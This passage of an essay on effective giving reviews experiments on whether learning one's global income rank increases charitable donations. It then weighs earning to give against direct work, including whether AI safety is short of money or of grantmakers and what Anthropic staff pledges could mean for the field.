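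### Four experiments

Nair told a random half of a representative American sample about the global income distribution, then asked everyone to divide $20 between themselves and various charities. According to Our World in Data, the informed group gave 15.7% to international charities and the control group 10.1%, an increase of 55%, or $1.12 per person. Only one participant in ten had a real $20 to divide, but real donations also rose, from $122 to $196 in total. Informed participants were also more likely to support foreign aid. Nair adds that people who had already guessed correctly didn't change their views on aid, as one would expect if the correction was what mattered.

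Fehr and colleagues found no such effect in Germany. Interviewers visited 1,392 people at home and told a random half their true national and global ranks. Everyone then divided €50 between themselves and a poor household in Kenya or Uganda, and the researchers carried out the decisions of one person in seven. Learning that they ranked higher in the world than they had thought had no detectable effect on people's support for global redistribution and almost none on how much they gave. For someone who had guessed 15 points too low, the estimated change in the gift was about zero, with a margin of error of about €1.20 based on the published standard errors.

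The Germans had taken in the information. A year later, those who had seen their global rank still guessed it somewhat more accurately, and so did other members of their households.

*Communicating Global Income Rank Increases Charitable Donations* (Spiteri, Maier and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect in the United States. The study recruited people with household incomes of at least $40,000 and told some of them their global rank and how many times the median their income was. Everyone then decided how much of a possible $100 bonus to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Informed participants gave $48.60 on average, compared with $40.40 in the control group, which is a small effect by the usual standards (*d* = 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation).

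The ranks in this experiment were often modest. The paper's sample message places a family of six with $109,000 in the richest 23%, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on telling people they are in the top 1%.

Spiteri and colleagues also tried to stop people from changing their standard for how much to give once they knew their own rank. Before learning their rank, some participants said how much people in the top 40%, 10%, 1% and so on ought to give. This made no clear difference to donations. Gifts averaged $47.10 when participants answered this question and received rank information, and $43.40 when they only answered the question.

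The final sample of 1,142 excludes 76 people who saw a faulty rank or no rank at all. All of them had to come from the groups meant to receive rank information, so those groups may no longer be perfectly comparable with the others.

*Zero-Sum Views Reduce Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,116 British adults that tested both rank information and zero-sum thinking. Half of the participants recalled a time when one person's success had meant another's loss, which primed them to see the world as zero-sum. The other half recalled a time when several people had succeeded without harming anyone. A random half of each group then saw their household's place in the global income distribution. Everyone could give some or all of a £1 bonus to an anti-poverty charity.

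Without rank information, 83% of the positive-sum group gave something, and zero-sum priming lowered this share by 6.7 percentage points. Rank information lowered the share by 2.7 points in the positive-sum group, which could easily be chance, and raised it by 4.4 points in the zero-sum group, a difference of 7.1 points between the two effects. Among informed participants, the two groups were therefore almost equally likely to give. Balietti and Marino-Fages conclude that rank information offset the priming, but more than a third of the narrowing came from the fall in the positive-sum group.

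The design can't show how rank information affects giving without priming, because every participant had been primed in one of two ways. Averaging the two groups doesn't solve this, since neither represents people in their ordinary frame of mind. The average effect is 0.9 points on the chance of giving and about 3p on the amount, and neither is clearly different from zero.

### Why the results differ

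| Experiment | What people learned | Average underestimate | Average real money at stake | Change in share given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nair, US | Global distribution, including the median | 27 points | $2 | +5.6 points |
| Fehr and colleagues, Germany | Global and national rank | 15 points | €3.57 | about 0 |
| Spiteri and colleagues, US | Global rank and multiple of the median | not measured | $0.07 | +8.2 points |
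| Balietti and Marino-Fages, UK | Global income decile | 24 points | £1 | +3 points, uncertain |

Spiteri and colleagues suggest that the country matters. Germans pay higher taxes and tend to see redistribution as the state's job, while private giving plays a larger role in the US. The German participants also had less room to become more generous, since their control group already gave the African household 64% of the money.

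Another possible reason is that the Germans also saw their national rank. Fehr and colleagues point out that people who learn only their global rank may infer that they are also richer than they thought within their own country. That could be what moved the Americans. In the German data, right-of-centre participants gave more to the African household after learning that they ranked higher in Germany, which offers some support for this explanation. But this was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result may be chance.

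The size of the misperception probably explains less. Germans misjudged their rank by less, but the German analysis estimates the effect per point of correction. Even if they had been off by 27 points, like the Americans in Nair's study, the top of the 95% range for the effect would be about €2 of the €50, or 4%, which is half the effect that Spiteri and colleagues found.

Both American experiments also gave people information about the median income, while the German and British ones gave only ranks. Perhaps people respond more to hearing that they have ten times the typical income than to hearing that they are in the top tenth. We can't separate this explanation from the first because both of these experiments were in the same country. Spiteri and colleagues propose testing the two messages separately.

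### From a bonus to a salary

None of these experiments asked people to give away money they had earned. Spiteri and colleagues cite evidence that people are less generous with earned income than with a windfall, though using earned income might lower donations equally in both groups. Promising an extra $8.20 also cost participants less than a cent on average, because only one in about 1,400 would receive the $100, whereas the 10% Pledge would cost the graduate $5,450 every year.

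The giving decisions were also one-off, made within minutes of hearing the information. Fehr and colleagues went back to their participants after a year but didn't repeat the giving task. Nair didn't know how long the new attitudes would last. No one in the four experiments had the chance to take a pledge.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people who use Giving What We Can's calculator go on to give or pledge. The closest evidence is the organisation's survey of its members, but it covers only people who had already pledged, often after years of hearing about global inequality from Giving What We Can. The organisation describes the survey as exploratory and warns of selection bias.

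Giving What We Can also reports that the calculator is its most visited page, but this is weak evidence that it persuades anyone, because people may want to know their global rank without giving more once they learn it. In the study that found no effect on giving, Germans who had not yet seen their rank were willing to pay €5.71 on average to learn it. Giving What We Can runs both the calculator and the pledge, so it could test the calculator's effect by showing it to a random half of new visitors and comparing how much each half had given a few years later.

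## What does the argument imply for choosing a career and a cause, including AI safety?

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, first suggests that people may not need to change careers. Its chapter on giving tells readers to take whichever job they find most rewarding and give away a tenth of their pay. That may be a smaller sacrifice than teaching or working for a charity, which often pays less than half as much as the private sector. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical doctor saves three lives over a career, while donating a tenth of the average graduate's pay saves more than 80, so the donor does over 20 times as much for people's health.

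At GiveWell's current costs, the donor saves 40 to 60 lives by giving a tenth of take-home pay, or 13 to 20 times the doctor's three. An earlier edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs help people the most?*, came closer to this estimate, at about 40. The doctor's figure is low partly because medicine has added less to lifespans than people assume. Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, told EconTalk (2026) that healthcare has added a couple of years, while much of the gain came from sanitation, public health and greater wealth.

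A doctor who donates a tenth of an average graduate's salary saves the same 40 to 60 lives on top of the three, so the comparison is no reason to leave medicine. But it does imply that a job chosen for the good it does should do more good than the person could do by donating.

### Earning to give

If donating a tenth of an ordinary salary does this much good, donating a tenth of a larger salary does more, and donating half of it does even more. Earning to give means choosing a better-paid job in order to donate more. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* calls it "just an extension of this principle".

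The guide's main example is Jeff Kaufman, who retrained as a software engineer and went to work at Google. In a rough comparison using 2012 salaries, he earns $250,000 and gives away half. The $125,000 he keeps is nearly twice the $65,000 he might have earned running a nonprofit, and the $125,000 he gives would almost pay for two people to do that job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, Kaufman and his wife, Julia Wise, gave about $2 million over 13 years. Kaufman estimated that the half that went to charities GiveWell recommends had saved around 200 lives.

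The extension increases the donor's sacrifice as well as the donation. On the logarithmic rule, giving away half of one's income reduces wellbeing 6.6 times as much as giving away a tenth, while the donation is five times as large. Kaufman's sacrifice was small only compared with the nonprofit salary, and that comparison doesn't apply to someone who would have taken the well-paid job anyway.

The arithmetic is also the same whether the money was earned or stolen. 80,000 Hours once featured Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of earning to give. He built up tens of billions of dollars through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which misappropriated billions in customer deposits, and a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison. 80,000 Hours now advises against taking a harmful job even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm. This is a sensible rule, but it comes from ordinary morality rather than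 from the income argument.

The 80,000 Hours guide treats earning to give as a baseline that could save perhaps 100 lives or more, and expects most readers to do better in research, government, communication or building organisations. The earlier edition recommended it to only about 10% of the people 80,000 Hours advised individually, although many people think it is the organisation's top recommendation. Earning to give suits people who are good at a lucrative job and don't have an equally good option in direct work, or who want to support a cause that is short of money. It also leaves them free to switch causes later, which is harder for someone who has spent ten years specialising in one.

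### Why might working hours be worth more?

To introduce the rest of the guide, the chapter on giving ends with the claim that if a tenth of your income can achieve so much, your whole 80,000 hours could achieve something "huge". This doesn't follow directly. A tenth of the average graduate's pay goes a long way because the recipients are very poor, but their poverty doesn't make the graduate's working hours more valuable. An employer also has to pay for those hours. A worker's contribution is the value they add beyond their salary and beyond what the next-best candidate would have added.

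Even so, the claim is often true, because the threshold is low. If the organisation does as much good per dollar as the charity, a graduate who would otherwise give $5,450 a year needs to be worth only $5,450 a year more to it than the next candidate at the same salary. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often said they would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in donations to keep a key member of staff. Those answers are hypothetical and are about the people hardest to replace, so a typical applicant should expect to be worth much less. For Kaufman the threshold was $125,000. He left Google in 2022 for a project that monitors wastewater for new pandemics and now leads it. He thinks he does much more good by working there than he would by donating, because the organisation is shorter of talent than of money.

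Russ Roberts, who interviewed Todd for EconTalk, suggested that a well-paid job may do a lot of good in itself, since people pay for what they value. Todd agreed that pay and social value are correlated but thought the link was very weak for the most neglected problems, because those affected, such as future generations and farmed animals, don't buy anything.

80,000 Hours also extends the argument from money to politics. People born in a country with a large economy or population have influence over trade, migration and climate policy by the same luck that made them rich. Its example is a US presidential election in which one candidate would spend an extra 0.2% of GDP on foreign aid, or $187 billion over four years. In a contested state, a single vote has between a one in 10 million and a one in a million chance of deciding the result. 80,000 Hours uses the higher chance, which makes the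 vote worth $187,000 of aid. The lower chance gives $18,700, and in a safe state the value is close to zero. Even $18,700 is a lot of aid for an hour of someone's time, though the voter has to know which candidate will really spend more, and government aid may do less good per dollar than GiveWell's charities.

### What carries over to other causes?

The guide's case for giving is about global health, but 80,000 Hours adds that if another problem is more pressing, the case for donating is "even stronger", because donors can support that instead. The logic is sound, since having another option can't make the best option worse. But the evidence for the argument comes from programmes for very poor people, and only part of it applies to other problems.

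The donor's ability to pay applies to any cause. The average graduate can spare $5,450 whatever it buys, and the sacrifice is the same.

The welfare ratio of 68 depends on the recipient being poor, so it doesn't apply to donations to AI safety, meaning research and policy work intended to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These donations mostly pay skilled professionals. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, the graduate's gift pays for about two weeks of research, and forty years of such gifts pay for about 17 months. The researcher is probably richer than the donor, which would make the gift a poor use of money as a transfer of income. It is worth making only if the research does enough to prevent harm.

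Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, aims for each dollar to do over 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000. But according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, it applies this test only to global health and wellbeing. For AI safety, its grantmakers rely mostly on experience, conversations with colleagues, the results of similar grants and gut feeling. 80,000 Hours argues that Coefficient must think its AI grants are about as good, or it wouldn't make them. Coefficient's belief is only weak evidence that the grants are that good.

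At GiveWell's figure of $4,000 per life saved, $150,000 spent on malaria medicine saves about 37 lives. To match this, a year of the researcher's work would have to do as much good as saving 37 lives. Spending $1 billion on malaria medicine at the same rate would save 250,000 lives. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI safety would match that if it lowered the probability that advanced AI kills everyone by about one in 33,000. People who also count future generations, as 80,000 Hours does, would accept a far smaller reduction.

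Someone who thinks the risk is several percent, and that good research could remove a noticeable part of it, will find this bar very low. But no trial could detect a change of one in 33,000, or show whether the risk had risen or fallen. Researchers can test a malaria medicine programme by counting deaths in places with and without it, while a donor to AI safety has to trust a chain of judgments about how large the risk is, what would reduce it and who can do the work.

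The first dollars spent on a problem usually do more than later ones, so neglect matters too, for much the same reason that poverty matters in the original argument. If progress rose with the logarithm of spending, an extra dollar would do half as much each time total spending doubled. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, and Coefficient alone plans to give over $1 billion in 2026, so by this rule an extra dollar would now do less than a hundredth as much as it did in 2017. The real drop is probably smaller, because AI has become far more capable and there is more useful work to fund. But donors can't rely on an old estimate of how neglected the field is.

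### Is AI safety short of money or of people?

Coefficient Giving has reported shortages of both funding and grantmakers within a year. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded". In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), managing director Luke Muehlhauser described donors who hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars over the next several years but had too few people to find and check projects. He estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year.

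That is as much as 5,500 average graduates would give by donating a tenth of their take-home pay, but the comparison overstates the value of direct work relative to donating. Muehlhauser says that without the extra hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year, so the grantmaker mainly gets it spent sooner, and perhaps spent better. Speed may matter a lot if advanced AI is close. Few people can get these jobs. Muehlhauser says some roles suit new graduates, but a commenter pointed out that the people he gave as examples had all attended Harvard or Oxford.

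Another commenter asked why, if money was so plentiful, they could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want to depend less on Coefficient, and that money from other sources is scarcer. He said others could put more money to good use but wouldn't achieve enough with it to meet Coefficient's standard, or are waiting for its staff to reassess them. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore leave good projects short of money even when their largest funder has plenty.

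Individual donors can also fill some gaps that are unrelated to staffing. A 2024 forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, pointed out that foundations can't contribute to political campaigns and that many think tanks outside the United States don't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. An individual can give to both. Small sums can also matter to new projects. The Transformative AI Fund, which the grantmaking organisation EA Funds launched in August 2026, typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, so two graduates could together fund one of the smallest.

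The case against is that an ordinary donor has little way of knowing which funding gaps are real. Better-informed funders may have already rejected an unfunded project, and grants can do harm as well as fail. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and weak research that discredited a promising approach. If Coefficient would have funded the project anyway, the donor has only saved it $5,450, about one part in 180,000 of what it plans to give this year.

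80,000 Hours has a stake in this debate because Coefficient is its main funder and a former Coefficient employee wrote its grantmaking article. It discloses both facts.

### The turn towards AI

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so for years its guide has introduced readers to doing good through a cause it doesn't rank first. In 2025 it announced that it would focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and would do little or no research on careers in unrelated areas. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030 and wanted to act before governments had settled on laws. On its strategy page, 80,000 Hours (2026) calls the risks from advanced AI the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin" and estimates that only a few thousand people work on them.

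Some supporters objected. One commenter on the announcement wanted a separate organisation for AI, arguing that no newer project could quickly replace a trusted careers service that covered many causes. 80,000 Hours replied that its existing advice would stay online and that it still didn't think everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

It also went ahead with a new edition of Todd's book because the text was nearly finished, it had a publisher, and the book would reach more people and get them thinking about the impact of their careers, which would help with AI too. The 2026 edition covers how AI will change which skills are valuable. The current guide keeps the old order, with giving in part 3. In part 5, 80,000 Hours argues that global poverty is a far bigger and more solvable problem than social issues in rich countries, and that AI risk, pandemics and factory farming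 are bigger and more neglected still. Accepting the income argument in part 3 doesn't commit readers to that ranking, which needs its own defence.

Giving What We Can is more cautious about where to send the money. Since 2023 it has relied on two outside funds for its recommendations on catastrophic risks, including AI, and both are closing. One is EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund has replaced. The other is the Emerging Challenges Fund, run by the adviser Longview Philanthropy, which wants to concentrate on major donors. In four years, the Emerging Challenges Fund granted $3.5 million raised from more than 2,000 people, about a third of one percent of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI in 2026.

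Giving What We Can's researchers approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. They support the Transformative AI Fund but don't yet recommend it, and plan to evaluate it in early 2027. Someone giving a tenth of their salary in December 2026 can choose among several health programmes with published costs per life saved. For AI safety, they can give to a fund that Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated, or to its own Risks and Resilience Fund, which will hold at least part of the money until the new evaluations are finished.

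### When the donors work at AI companies

A threshold of $70,000 puts a software engineer and a billionaire in the same top 1%, but a 10% donation from the engineer pays for two or three weeks of a researcher's time, while one from the billionaire could pay for a whole institute. The difference matters for AI safety because many of its potential donors own shares in AI companies. All seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Transformer, March 2026) valued those pledges at about $37.8 billion if the company went public at its valuation of $380 billion. By August, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported a target valuation more than five times as high.

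80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37–100 billion a year to all causes once both companies are public. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion. If the new money arrives, even a small share of it would transform the field. But the pledges aren't legally binding, share prices can fall, and David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first.

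The prospect of large donations soon is a reason for a donor on an ordinary salary to give earlier. In a December 2025 post that Transformer describes, Kaufman reasoned that a dollar is worth more to a charity now if a large amount of money will reach it next year. This applies most to young organisations, which need time to grow before they can use larger sums.

It also makes donations from people with no ties to AI companies, such as a nurse giving $5,450, more useful to groups that have to judge those companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Other groups, such as PauseAI, campaign against the companies outright. According to Transformer, PauseAI is unlikely to receive much of Anthropic's wealth.
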